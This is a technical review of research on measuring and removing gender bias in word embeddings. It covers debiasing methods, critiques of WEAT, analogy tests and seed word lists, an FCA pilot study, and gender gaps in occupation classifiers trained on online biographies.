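The proof treats an embedding as a compressed table. Let M(w,x) measure how strongly word w is associated with neighbour x in the training text. Skip-gram and GloVe both look, in effect, for word vectors w and neighbour vectors c(x) whose inner product w·c(x) equals M(w,x). The researchers choose a set S of word pairs, such as she–he, and call a word w unbiased with respect to S if M(w,x) = M(w,y) for every pair (x,y) in S. They assume that the vectors reproduce the table exactly and that each word's neighbour vector is its word vector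 multiplied by a constant λ, the same for all words. Then

M(w,x) − M(w,y) = λ w·(x − y)

Removing the part of w along the differences x − y makes the right-hand side zero. In a table rebuilt from the new vectors, w therefore has the same association with both words of every pair in S, as it would in a table built from a balanced corpus.

The theorem holds only if the vectors reproduce the table exactly, but real vectors only approximate it, because a few hundred numbers per word can't hold all of it. It also requires keeping the vectors' original lengths and deleting every direction that the pair differences span. Hard debiasing as Bolukbasi and colleagues used it first rescales all the vectors to length 1 and then deletes only the main direction, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

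The theorem covers only the pairs in S, even when its conditions hold. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that balancing a word between "man" and "woman" doesn't ensure it is balanced between "policeman" and "policewoman". They suggest this may explain why words still cluster by gender.

The four-word example shows why the theorem and the clusters are compatible. Add "she" at (0.6, 0, 0.8) and "he" at (−0.6, 0, 0.8), and let λ be 1. These are the entries for "nurse" in the table M before and after deleting the gender direction, this time without rescaling:

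| Association of "nurse" with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| she | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| he | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| receptionist | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| captain | −0.54 | −0.18 |

The theorem concerns the first two rows, which become equal, but the clusters depend on the last two, which remain unequal. In a corpus that is unbiased in the theorem's sense, "nurse" appears with "she" no more often than with "he", but it still appears near "receptionist". The closest real equivalent to such a corpus is text with swapped genders. Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained vectors on a gender-swapped Wikipedia, and a classifier could still use those vectors to recover the original gender associations of most test words.

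Ethayarajh and colleagues used the same mathematics to check whether skip-gram adds gender associations. They compared vectors trained on Wikipedia with what would be predicted from the word counts alone. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average strength of the gender association was nearly the same in the text (0.125) and the vectors (0.119). For 68 stereotyped words, it rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the vectors, and for "nurse" it rose from 0.190 to 1.047. The researchers attribute the increase to skip-gram's tendency to place words with similar contexts close together. The exact amounts are uncertain because the prediction uses two constants that the team had to estimate.

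### What the clusters prove

Not all of the 1,000 words in the clustering experiment are stereotypes. The five with the strongest bias towards women were "petite", "mums", "bra", "breastfeeding" and "sassy". The list for men started with "rookie", "burly", "hero", "training camp" and "journeyman", and later included "teammates" and "knee surgery". "Bra" and "breastfeeding" are linked to women because of what they mean. Many of the men's words come from sports coverage, which is presumably mostly about men. An algorithm that separated sport from clothing and childcare would match many of these words to the right gender without detecting any prejudice.

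Some of the 92.5% therefore reflects ordinary meaning, and nobody knows how much. Cafferata and Beiró make the same point with the word "bra" and argue that a good method would keep such associations. George and colleagues add that it is unclear how far apart stereotyped words should be, because a word's stereotype can often be guessed from its legitimate meaning. It is not obvious that a method should aim for 50% if reaching that score means separating words with related meanings.

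The experiment with professions is more convincing, because most jobs don't have a gender by definition. But "nurse" and "midwife" would be neighbours even without stereotypes, since the jobs are similar.

Gonen and Goldberg were worried that programs using word vectors might discriminate. They call gender-stereotyped analogies "party tricks" and think a program is more likely to discriminate by linking one stereotyped word to another. For example, a classifier trained on past hiring decisions could learn to favor men this way. The experiments show that debiased vectors still contain the gender information such a classifier would need, but not that any classifier would use it, which depends on the decisions in its training data.

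Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, report that in the untreated Google News vectors, "hostess" is closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback", a position in American football, while "cab driver" is closer to "cornerback". A college sport on a CV could therefore act as a proxy, making an applicant look better suited to one job than to another. The researchers' program groups first names by their vectors and then searches for words associated with each group, so it doesn't need a list of biases to look for. It found 2,713 combinations of associations that could act as proxies, and in 99% of them the words were related as expected. That figure is less surprising than it sounds, because the program had picked the words for their closeness to the same groups of names.

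Swinger and colleagues also ran their program on the hard-debiased vectors. The groups of names were still sharply divided by gender, but the program found far fewer significant associations between the most gendered groups and other words. Hard debiasing also roughly halved the stereotype gap in Zhao and colleagues' pronoun task. Removal can evidently weaken harmful associations while leaving the clusters almost intact, so a clustering score is a poor guide to how a program that uses the embedding will behave. Still, the experiments show that an embedding with no direct bias is not necessarily neutral.

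### Choosing which words to change

A removal method can also fail because it treats the wrong words as neutral. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the extended list of gendered words that hard debiasing leaves unchanged included "wolf cub" and "au lait" but not "godfather". In their test, hard debiasing preserved only 16.5% of appropriate strongly gendered analogies, such as king–queen, but 80.0% of stereotyped ones.

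They proposed a rule that needs no hand-labelled list of gendered words. For each word, it calculates one inner product with the usual gender direction and another with a direction derived from stereotyped pairs such as doctor–midwife. If the second inner product is larger in absolute value, the word is neutralised. This preserved 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the stereotyped ones.

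The rule's success on selected analogies evidently didn't carry over to the wider vocabulary. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues, 2020) tested the rule directly on 704 words, half of them gendered by definition. It classified only 59% correctly, when guessing would get 50%. The classifier from the 2016 paper got 79% right, and Kumar and colleagues' own method, which looks for words like "man" and "girl" in dictionary definitions, got 86%.

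### Attempts to remove the rest

Several teams tried to remove the gender information that Gonen and Goldberg had found. Wang and colleagues discovered that simple changes in how often words occur can interfere with debiasing, and they proposed a method in *Double-Hard Debias* (2020). According to George and colleagues, the method deletes both the usual gender direction and a direction defined by the most gender-biased words. Wang and colleagues report that it reduces bias more than other methods and keeps the vectors useful. James and Alvarez-Melis instead tried to equalise each word's association with its masculine and feminine neighbours.

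Kumar and colleagues also worked on neighbours. For each neutral word, their program, RAN-Debias, finds those of its 100 nearest neighbours that owe more than 5% of their similarity to gender, according to β, the measure of indirect bias from the 2016 paper. It then searches for a new vector that minimises

F = ⅛R + ¾A + ⅛N

R is the average absolute cosine similarity between the new vector and those neighbours, so reducing it moves the vector away from them. A grows as the new vector turns away from the old one, so keeping A small protects the word's meaning. N is the absolute cosine similarity between the new vector and the gender direction. In the original GloVe vectors, "housekeeper" was the 29th nearest neighbour of "nurse". It fell to 54th after hard debiasing and to 152nd with RAN-Debias, while "midwife" stayed second.

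On the pronoun sentences that require world knowledge, RAN-Debias reduced the stereotype gap from 30.2 points to 0.4. The score on stereotypical sentences fell from 76.2 to 61.4 and the score on the others rose from 46.0 to 61.8, so the average rose slightly. On ordinary text, the score was 66.2, compared with 66.5 for untreated vectors. This is the best task result from any of these repairs. Kumar and colleagues' own measure of biased neighbours is weaker evidence, because it uses β, which RAN-Debias also uses to choose the neighbours it pushes away. Their result shows that a pronoun program can do without gender stereotypes, but they don't report the clustering experiment, so it doesn't show whether the clusters remain.

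Shin, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embeddings with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation*, did repeat that experiment. They trained a neural network to split each vector into 295 numbers for meaning and 5 for gender. For each neutral word, the network created a second vector with the opposite gender, and they used the midpoint of the two as the new vector. The clusters from one version of the method matched gender less closely than those from any other method they compared. When 18 people rated analogies made with that version's vectors, the average score for freedom from gender bias rose from 0.447 to 0.615, but the score for making sense fell from 0.875 to 0.744.

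George and colleagues change the word counts before training. Let s record whether the text around a pair of words leans male, female or neither. The probability that word a occurs near word b is

P(a,b) = Σ P(a|b,s) P(s|b) P(b)

where the sum runs over the three values of s. The program replaces P(s|b), the mix of contexts in which b occurs, with P(s), the mix in the whole corpus. Suppose text mentions male engineers twice as often as female ones and calls the men handsome three times as often. If the women's rate is 1, the average rate is ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 1 = 7/3. With equal numbers of men and women it would be 2, so the count for "handsome" near "engineer" should shrink to 6/7 of what it was.

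The team used WEAT, rather than cluster counts, to measure specific stereotypes, such as whether adjectives like "handsome" are associated with men's professions and adjectives like "sentimental" with women's. The median effect size over ten training runs was 1.14 for ordinary GloVe, 1.03 with gender swapping and 0.81 with the new method. When the same adjectives were tested with maths and arts words, it fell only from 1.31 to 1.14. The researchers call their results modest, but their test at least makes clear which association should disappear.

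Cafferata and Beiró returned to deleting directions in 2026, but derived them from first names instead of gendered pairs. They sampled a million differences between the vectors of 12,447 names, found the main directions by principal component analysis, and deleted enough of them to account for 35% of the variation. Since names also differ by ethnicity, religion and age, they aimed to reduce several biases at once. They then repeated three of the 2019 experiments.

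| Vectors | Clusters match gender | Classifier correct | Correlation for professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 98.9% | 99.9% | 0.800 |
| Hard debiasing | 91.4% | 97.5% | 0.713 |
| GN-GloVe | 86.6% | 99.8% | 0.786 |
| Name-based method | 94.5% | 97.3% | 0.701 |

By these measures, the name-based method is hardly better than hard debiasing, and its clusters are worse. However, its vectors matched people's ratings of word similarity better than the original vectors did on all five standard tests. Cafferata and Beiró regard only the correlation for professions as harmful bias that should fall to zero, and it was still 0.701 seven years after the original experiments.

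### Adversarial debiasing

Gonen and Goldberg expected adversarial debiasing to fail in the same way, but they didn't test it. This method trains word vectors against a second program that tries to detect gender in them. Kenna tested it in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings* (2021), training on a single book, *Metamorphosis*, which gave a vocabulary of 1,312 words. The second program had to predict each word's projection onto the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she".

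| Vectors | Clusters match gender | Correlation of bias with male neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 99.4% | 0.884 |
| Gender direction deleted | 88.9% | 0.693 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 66% | 0.431 |

These figures are much lower than those deletion achieved and count against the prediction, but they are easy to overrate. With 300 numbers per word and so little text, the vectors are unlike those used in software, and Kenna didn't test whether they still captured what words mean. The adversarial vectors also had twice as much training as the untreated ones. Without a comparison that had the extra training but no adversary, we can't tell how much of the change came from the adversary. Kenna presents the result as a reason for larger experiments.

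### One direction or many

The repairs are based on different assumptions about where the remaining associations are. If they lie along a few more directions, deleting those directions should be enough. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi tested this in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (June 2026), using GloVe, word2vec and FastText embeddings. They applied principal component analysis to the differences between gendered word pairs and deleted the resulting directions, called components, first one at a time and then cumulatively.

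The first component accounted for about 48% of the variation among the pairs, the first five for nearly 80% and the first ten for over 93%. Deleting only the first brought direct bias almost to zero in all three embeddings, and deleting any of the others made almost no difference to it. No single component had much effect on WEAT scores, which fell slowly and unevenly, sometimes rising again, as the researchers deleted more components. With more deletions, words also moved further from their original positions and lost more of their original neighbours.

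Some of these results follow from the definitions. The first component is nearly the same as the gender direction, so deleting it was bound to remove direct bias, and each further deletion can only move a word further from where it started. The WEAT result does not follow from the definitions, but it fits what Gonen and Goldberg found. Stereotyped associations are spread over many directions that also hold the ordinary meanings of words, so Kresin and colleagues found no number of deletions that worked best for every embedding and every measure.

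## 2019 to 2021: faults in analogies, association tests and word lists

Kresin and colleagues found that whether a removal method seems to work depends on how researchers measure bias. Several teams had already begun checking the measures, and between 2019 and 2021 they showed that analogies and WEAT can indicate bias where none exists, and that changing a few seed words can switch an occupation's measured association from male to female.

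### A rule in the analogy code

The best-known evidence of bias in embeddings is the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the standard code for solving analogies never returns a word from the question, so "computer programmer" was not a possible answer.

Given three words a, b and c, the program looks for the word d with the highest value of

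cos(d, b) + cos(d, c) − cos(d, a)

In "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", a is "man", b is "doctor" and c is "woman", and the program rules out all three as answers. This makes sense for the puzzles researchers first used to test embeddings, such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", where the four words always differ. But when the question is about an occupation, the unprejudiced answer is the same occupation, in this case "doctor", which the rule excludes. Nissim and colleagues removed the rule and tried three well-known questions on the Google News vectors.

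| Question | Answer with the rule | Answer without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to … | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to … | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to … | homemaker | computer programmer |

The new answers are weak evidence that the embedding is free of stereotypes. Without the rule, the program also answers that man is to king as woman is to king, and its accuracy on a standard set of analogies falls from 74% to 21%. This happens because the first term of the formula takes its highest possible value, 1, when d is the same word as b. "Homemaker" has a similarity of only 0.50 with "computer programmer", so to be chosen instead it would have to lean towards "woman" and away from "man" by at least 0.50 more than "computer programmer" does. Few words lean that far. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness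 and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, measured the lean of 48,088 words with ten gendered pairs and found a standard deviation of 0.053. The program would therefore answer "doctor" even if the embedding contained a strong stereotype.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had used a different formula for their main experiment, which searched for whole pairs of words that differ in the same direction as "she" and "he". Nissim and colleagues consider it less subjective, because the researcher supplies only two words. But its results depend on two settings: how many words the program searches, and the threshold δ, the greatest distance it allows between the two words of a pair. These are some of its answers for "man is to doctor as woman is to what?":

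| Words searched | δ = 0.8 | δ = 1.0 | δ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | doctors | nurse | woman |
| 50,000 | doctors | midwife | woman |
| 100,000 | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 500,000 | gynecologist | gynecologist | nurse midwife |

The 2016 study used 50,000 words and a δ of 1. "Gynecologist" is the 51,839th most frequent entry, so the program never considered it.

Another problem is that the program may be matching doctors to their patients rather than to the doctor's gender. With the standard formula, the top ten answers for "woman" include "gynecologist", "obstetrician" and "midwife", all of whom treat women. When Nissim and colleagues replaced "woman" with "dog", the answer was "veterinarian".

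Researchers also choose which questions to ask and which answers to report. In the first version of *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (2019), Manzini and colleagues presented the title analogy as evidence of prejudice against black people. They had accidentally reversed the question. The program had completed "Caucasian is to criminal as black is to" with "police", and they had still found a "biased" answer by looking through its top results. They later corrected the mistake and changed their examples. Nissim and colleagues couldn't reasonably reproduce four of the six analogies in the third version. One reported answer, "warzone", ranked 7,172nd on average.

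Nissim and colleagues nevertheless accept that embeddings encode human biases and object only to using analogies as evidence. Their criticism doesn't affect findings from other methods, such as the correlation between the vectors of occupations and the share of their workers who are women.

Zhang and colleagues went further and argued that the answer "homemaker" has nothing to do with gender bias. "Man" and "woman" have a similarity of 0.77, so subtracting one and adding the other hardly moves a vector, and the program returns a word close to the one it started with. For example, it completes "man is to apple as woman is to" with "apples". "Homemaker" and "computer programmer" are also fairly similar, at 0.50, while random pairs of words average 0.13.

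This explains why the answer is a word like "homemaker" rather than "umbrella". It doesn't explain why the program chose "homemaker" over other words that resemble "computer programmer", and Zhang and colleagues don't show that "homemaker" is the closest of them. Among similar words, the formula's other two terms, which measure closeness to "woman" and "man", can determine the answer. In the 2016 search for pairs, similarity only determined which pairs were eligible, and the ranking depended on the direction of the difference between the two words. Zhang and colleagues overlook this ranking when they dismiss the search as one for similar words.

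### Two proofs against WEAT

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that deleting gender directions works under certain conditions. They used the same mathematics to criticize WEAT, which compares the average cosine similarities between lists of words.

The first proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues concerns word frequency. They call a word w unbiased between "she" and "he" if its inner products with the two vectors are equal. WEAT uses cosines, which also divide by the lengths of the vectors, and earlier researchers had found that a vector's length depends on how common the word is. Suppose w has length 2 and an inner product of 1 with both pronouns, while "she" has length 2 and "he" has length 2.5. The cosine is 1/(2 × 2) = 0.25 with "she" and 1/(2 × 2.5) = 0.20 with "he", so WEAT scores an unbiased word as leaning towards women. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that for skip-gram vectors that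 reproduce the word counts exactly, an unbiased word has equal cosines with the two pronouns only if the pronouns are equally frequent.

They expected this to matter little for gender, because words like "man" and "woman" are about equally common. But the pronoun "he" occurs 11.8 million times in the 2021 English Wikipedia and "she" 3.5 million times, according to *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* by Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023). To test the effect of such differences, Valentini and colleagues made five versions of Wikipedia with all the words in random order and trained embeddings on each. Shuffling preserves how often each word occurs but destroys its contexts, so no word can have a real association with either gender.

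The vectors still showed gender bias. In both skip-gram and GloVe embeddings, more frequent words leaned further towards the male words, and the effect was large for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. GloVe also made rare words lean female. A simpler measure, which uses raw counts to compare how probable a word is near female words and near male words, showed only a slight male skew at every frequency. These results are for single words. WEAT subtracts one target list's associations from another's, so the error should largely cancel if the two lists contain equally common words, but it won't if one list's words are much rarer.

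The second proof concerns the effect size. Suppose each target list contains one word, with associations s₁ and s₂. WEAT divides the difference, s₁ − s₂, by the standard deviation, which for two numbers is half the distance between them, so the effect size is

(s₁ − s₂) / (½|s₁ − s₂|) = 2 or −2

This is the largest value possible, however small the difference. Ethayarajh and colleagues could get almost any result they wanted for "door" and "curtain" by choosing the attribute words.

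| Attribute words | Test statistic | Effect size | p-value | Result for "door", compared with "curtain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| masculine, feminine | 0.021 | 2 | 0 | more male |
| woman, man | 0.071 | 2 | 0 | more female |
| girlish, boyish | −0.042 | −2 | 0.5 | inconclusive |

With "dog" and "cat" as targets and "womanly" and "manly" as attributes, the statistic was only 0.001 and the effect size was still 2.

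The p-values of zero come from the same quirk as in the earlier four-word example. Two words can be split in only two ways, so the usual convention would give a p-value of at least 0.5. In practice researchers use longer lists, as Caliskan and colleagues did, so the second proof doesn't refute their results.

Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. Their proofs support only the weaker claim that WEAT can report an association where there is none, because a difference in vector length could also hide a real one. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, found errors in both directions from a related cause. Cosines reliably reflect meaning only if the vectors spread out evenly, but in many models they cluster in a narrow cone. The average cosine between randomly chosen vectors is 0.192 in one GloVe embedding and 0.997 in GPT-2,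 so almost any two GPT-2 vectors look similar.

To correct this, Ono and colleagues replace each vector x with

Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here μ is the average vector and Σ is a table of how the coordinates vary together. The corrected vectors vary equally in every direction and stay as close as possible to the originals. They applied the correction to seven models and ran the ten original WEAT tests on each. Over 30% of the 70 results switched between significant and not significant, and effect sizes rose in some tests and fell in others. For the models with the most crowded vectors, the correction also improved scores on standard word-similarity tests, which is a reason to trust the corrected results more.

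### RIPA

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed to replace WEAT with the relational inner product association, or RIPA. It is the inner product of a word vector, at its original length, with a gender direction of length 1. For a single pair of words x and y,

RIPA(w) = w·(x − y) / ‖x − y‖

If skip-gram vectors reproduce the word counts exactly, this equals

K log [p(w|x) / p(w|y)]

where p(w|x) is the probability of finding w near x, and K is a number that depends on the pair. A word that is equally probable near "she" and near "he" gets a score of zero, even if "he" is three times as common. RIPA has no p-value. Whether an association is due to chance depends on how often the words occur together in the text, and the vectors don't record that. Ethayarajh and colleagues call WEAT's idea of statistical significance "disingenuous" for this reason.

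The second formula also predicts from the text alone how gendered a word's vector should be. The team used it to find that skip-gram amplifies the gender of stereotyped words but leaves most neutral words about as gendered as they were in the text. Skip-gram also amplifies the gender of legitimately gendered words, such as "queen" and "dad". For 164 of these, the average strength of the association rose from 0.231 in the text to 0.522 in the vectors, a larger increase than for stereotyped words.

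Single words can differ greatly from the average. "Housekeeper" leaned towards women by 0.132 in the Wikipedia text and by 0.927 in the vectors. "Doctor" also leaned towards women in the text but moved closer to neutral in the vectors, from 0.135 to 0.059. "Architect" went from 0.063 towards women to 0.162 towards men. An embedding can therefore contain a stereotype that counting the words near "she" and "he" would not reveal.

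Ethayarajh and colleagues also argued that RIPA barely depends on which pair of words defines gender, as long as the pairs have roughly the same difference, and gave man–woman and king–queen as an example. When Zhang and colleagues swapped one pair for the other on the Google News vectors, 91 of 320 professions (28%) changed from male to female or the reverse.

### What happens when the seed words change

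Zhang and colleagues tested other measures in the same way. They took the ten word pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues had combined into one gender direction, such as she–he and female–male, and scored the 320 professions with each pair separately. With only one pair, projection and WEAT's association score are the same formula. They also tested a measure, based on Gonen and Goldberg's work, that subtracts the share of a word's 100 nearest neighbours that lean male from the share that lean female.

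| Measure | Agreement between pairs on male or female | Changes of pair that moved the score by at least one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Projection or WEAT association | 0.45 | 69% |
| RIPA | 0.42 | 66% |
| Neighbours | 0.29 | 71% |

An agreement of 1 would mean that all ten word pairs placed each profession on the same side, male or female, and 0 is the level expected by chance. Only about a quarter of the professions stayed on one side for all ten pairs with projection or RIPA, and fewer than 15% did with the neighbour measure. RIPA classes "surgeon" as male if she–he defines gender and as female if woman–man does. Projection onto she–he classes "surgeon" as male but "surgeons" as female.

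Some of these changes are harmless, because a profession with almost no gender lean can easily switch direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues had also combined the pairs to avoid this problem. But the measures did poorly even on words with a known gender. On 26 animal words such as "lioness" and "rooster", projection's average agreement with the right answer was 0.42, equivalent to about 71% correct, when guessing would get 50%.

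Zhang and colleagues also tested 58 words for traits that a 1974 psychological inventory classed as desirable in men or in women. The agreement was only 0.17, and with woman–man the feminine trait "compassionate" was scored as male. Stereotypes may have changed since 1974, which could explain these results but not the errors with animals.

Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, traced the origins of such word lists. They collected 178 lists from 18 widely cited papers and found that seven papers had reused lists from earlier bias research. Some lists contained the prejudices they were supposed to detect. One for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled". One for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", so a test of whether women are associated with housework would partly compare women with themselves. A list of unpleasant words included "cancer", "poverty" and "jail", which may be more common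 in text about some groups even if the writers aren't hostile to those groups.

To show how much the choice of word list matters, Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar who wants to know whether book reviews portray women more negatively in some genres than in others. They trained one embedding on reviews of romances and another on reviews of history and biography, then measured how close six published lists of female words were to unpleasant words. The results were consistent across lists for romances but varied widely for history and biography. Depending on the list, the scholar would have found the two genres alike or reported a clear difference between them.

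They also measured how well each pair of lists separates when a program projects the vocabulary onto the difference between them. The score is the gap between the two lists' average ranks, on a scale from 0 to 1. In vectors trained on Wikipedia articles, a pair of lists with words like "sister" and "brother" scored 0.909. Another pair meant to represent the same genders, with words like "countrywoman", "witches", "countryman" and "wizards", scored 0.375. A list of surnames for black Americans and another for white Americans scored 0.050, and both lists included "Harris" and "Robinson".

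The way the words are paired can also change the result. In vectors trained on *New York Times* articles, one component dominated the variation among the ten gendered pairs, as in the 2016 study, but the dominance disappeared when Antoniak and Mimno matched the female and male words at random. For social class pairs, such as "richest" and "poorest", the first component accounted for more of the variation under random matching than under the intended matching. A dominant component therefore does not prove that a direction represents what the researcher intended.

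Antoniak and Mimno think researchers still need seed words. They recommend tracing where a list came from, comparing it with alternatives and publishing it in full. For one of the 18 papers, they couldn't find the complete list.

### The Financial Conduct Authority's pilot

The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in the UK, tried several of these measures together in a January 2025 research note, which is not guidance for firms. In the note, *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025) explain that firms still use word embeddings as a cheap alternative to large language models, and that biased vectors could lead a chatbot or an advice service to treat customers differently.

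The team tested three fixed embeddings (GloVe, word2vec and one from the library spaCy) and vectors from three language models (BERT, SBERT and GPT-2). They hard-debiased each for gender, age, ethnicity, region, disability and socioeconomic background in turn, and compared four measures before and after. The measures gave conflicting results about whether debiasing had helped.

On analogy tests, debiasing appeared to have made matters worse. Across the six embeddings, the number of biased answers fell from 15 to 14 for gender but rose from 10 to 32 for ethnicity and from 28 to 78 for disability. Much of the increase probably came from damage to the vectors rather than new prejudice. The number of nonsensical answers rose from 33 to 66 out of 95 for GloVe, and GPT-2 gave "uncle" as the answer to every question with "man" and "woman". The debiased spaCy vectors gave "unemployed" as the answer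 to ten of the 15 questions about rich and poor. The team counted that answer as bias when it fitted a stereotype.

Using WEAT, Dwyer and colleagues found some of the expected stereotypes, such as an association between age and responsibility, and these mostly weakened after debiasing. But they report no significant evidence that any of the embeddings linked men with work and women with family. Caliskan and colleagues had found a very strong association between men's names and careers in the same word2vec vectors. Dwyer and colleagues suspect their result differs because they used words like "he" and "she" instead of names.

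The stereotype they report as missing may be present in their results. For word2vec, the effect size was −0.57 and the p-value 0.996. WEFE, the software package they used, tests by default for an association in one direction only, so a p-value this close to 1 points to a strong association in the opposite direction. The note's appendix puts the female word first in almost every pair and the work words before the family words. If the team entered the lists in that order, the negative score means that male words were closer to work and female words to family, in line with the stereotype.

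The disability results fit this explanation. Words for disabled people, also listed first, scored −1.77 (p = 1.00) on the test with healthy and unhealthy words. The note again reports no significant stereotype. But the order remains uncertain because an example in the main text puts the male words first.

After hard debiasing, the word2vec score for the association of gender with work and family was −0.006. The score is little evidence of how well debiasing works, because the test used the same gendered word pairs that the method had made symmetrical.

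Direct bias also fell almost to zero in most of the embeddings, as it must. It stayed high or rose in BERT and GPT-2, but the measure may not have been detecting gender at all in those models. The most "male" words in GPT-2 included "fortunately" and "quartered", and the most "female" included "excuses" and "excavator". Many of the same words topped the lists for ethnicity, region and disability. This is unsurprising if GPT-2's vectors are as crowded as Ono and colleagues found.

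The fourth measure was a classifier that predicted each word's original lean from the debiased vectors. It was right for 92% of words when tested on gender in GloVe, and for more than 77% in every other combination of embedding and characteristic. This agrees with Gonen and Goldberg's experiments and is the clearest result of the pilot.

Dwyer and colleagues conclude that no single measure captures bias and that using several gives a fuller picture. Using several helps only if they don't share the same faults, and here the same list of word pairs defined gender for WEAT, direct bias and the labels the classifier had to predict. Dwyer and colleagues also recommend testing finished products, a step that none of the four measures can replace, for instance by checking whether a chatbot's answers change with a customer's demographic details or way of writing.

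## 2018 to 2019: gender gaps in occupation classifiers and the first attempts to hide gender from them

WEAT and similar measures can't show whether a stereotype in an embedding ever keeps anyone from getting a job. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) came closer by testing a task that recruiters have reason to automate. When recruiters search the web for candidates, they often have to work out what a person does for a living. The researchers trained classifiers to do this from online biographies and compared how often the classifiers were right for women and for men.

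### The biographies

The team searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for English lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations from sixteen crawls made between 2014 and 2018 and removed duplicates, which left 397,340 biographies with a median length of 72 words. People usually write these biographies themselves, in the third person, so the pronouns probably reflect the gender they identify with. The dataset records only women and men, a simplification the researchers acknowledge.

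Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, list the number of women and men in each occupation. The column headings are evidently swapped, since as printed they would make 91% of nurses men. With the headings corrected, the occupations divide as follows.

| Share of women | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Under 20% | rapper, DJ, surgeon, software engineer, composer |
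| 20% to 40% | comedian, architect, pastor, chiropractor, filmmaker, dentist, photographer, accountant, attorney |
| 40% to 60% | professor, personal trainer, painter, poet, physician, journalist |
| 60% to 80% | teacher, psychologist |
| Over 80% | interior designer, model, yoga teacher, paralegal, nurse, dietitian |

Professors account for about 30% of the biographies and rappers for less than half a percent.

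De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted the first sentence of each biography because it states the occupation. In their made-up example, they remove "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse", so the classifier has to predict "nurse" from Nancy's experience in patient support and diabetes. They used 65% of the biographies to train the classifiers, 10% to adjust them and 25% to test them.

They compared three ways of representing a text. A bag of words has one number for every word in the vocabulary, 1 if the biography contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. The embedding version averages the vectors of the words in the biography. Both feed a linear classifier. The third is a recurrent neural network, which reads the word vectors in order, forwards and backwards, and computes a new vector h(t) for each position t in the text. It also gives each position a score u(t) and represents the whole biography as

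x = Σ α(t) h(t), where α(t) = exp(u(t)) / Σ exp(u(s))

The sum in the denominator runs over all positions s, so the numbers α(t), called attention weights, add up to 1. They roughly indicate which words the network relies on.

The researchers trained each classifier twice, once on the full text and once on text without the person's first name, gendered pronouns, or the titles "Mr", "Mrs" or "Ms". They call removing these words scrubbing.

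### How a gap widens an imbalance

With names and pronouns left in, the true-positive-rate gap (the women's rate minus the men's) closely followed the share of women in each occupation. The correlation was 0.85 for the bag of words, 0.86 for the averaged embeddings and 0.82 for the neural network. The classifiers tended to miss women in male-dominated jobs and men in female-dominated ones. One would expect this from classifiers trained only for accuracy, because when a biography could belong to a surgeon or a nurse, the word "she" makes "nurse" more likely to be correct.

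The better bet costs female surgeons something. In the test data, 14.6% of surgeons were women. The bag-of-words classifier recognised 54.5% of the women and 71% of the men. Out of 10,000 surgeons, it would therefore find 796 of the 1,460 women and 6,063 of the 8,540 men. Women make up 796 of the 6,859 surgeons it finds, or 11.6%. In general,

women found / men found = (women / men) × (women's true positive rate / men's true positive rate)

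so whenever the minority in an occupation also has the lower rate, its share shrinks.

If the surgeons found in one search became the pool for the next, and the two rates stayed the same, the share of women would fall to 9.2% after the second search and 7.2% after the third. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran a similar simulation for ten rounds with the neural network. They let the gap change with the share of women, using a straight line fitted across the occupations, and the imbalances grew over the rounds. The simulation shows how repeated use could worsen imbalances, but it is not a forecast. It assumes that everyone the classifier misses leaves the pool, that nobody new joins, and that an occupation that loses women will have the same gap as one that had few to begin with. It also ignores the people wrongly labeled as surgeons, whom a recruiter would also see.

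To isolate the effect of pronouns, the team removed first names from the test biographies and swapped the other gendered words, without retraining the classifiers. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of people with the bag of words, 12.2% with averaged embeddings and 4.6% with the neural network. The people most affected included female rappers whom the classifier labelled as models, and male paralegals whom it labelled as attorneys, until the swap. The researchers note that the swap does not show what the classifier would have predicted if the person had been of the other gender, because other parts of the biography might then have been different too.

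### Scrubbing leaves proxies

Scrubbing narrowed the gaps, according to *What's in a Name?* (Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by the same team. The paper summarises the gaps across the 28 occupations by their root mean square, which gives large gaps more weight. For a simple bag-of-words classifier, scrubbing reduced this figure from 17.3 to 11.1 percentage points. The average true positive rate barely moved, from 78.8% to 78.5%, so the names and pronouns had added almost nothing to accuracy.

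But 11.1 points is still a large gap, and in the original study the gaps still correlated with the gender makeup of each occupation after scrubbing, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.74. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare scrubbing to the curtain that orchestras hang between musicians and judges at auditions, where the sound of a candidate's shoes may still reveal their gender.

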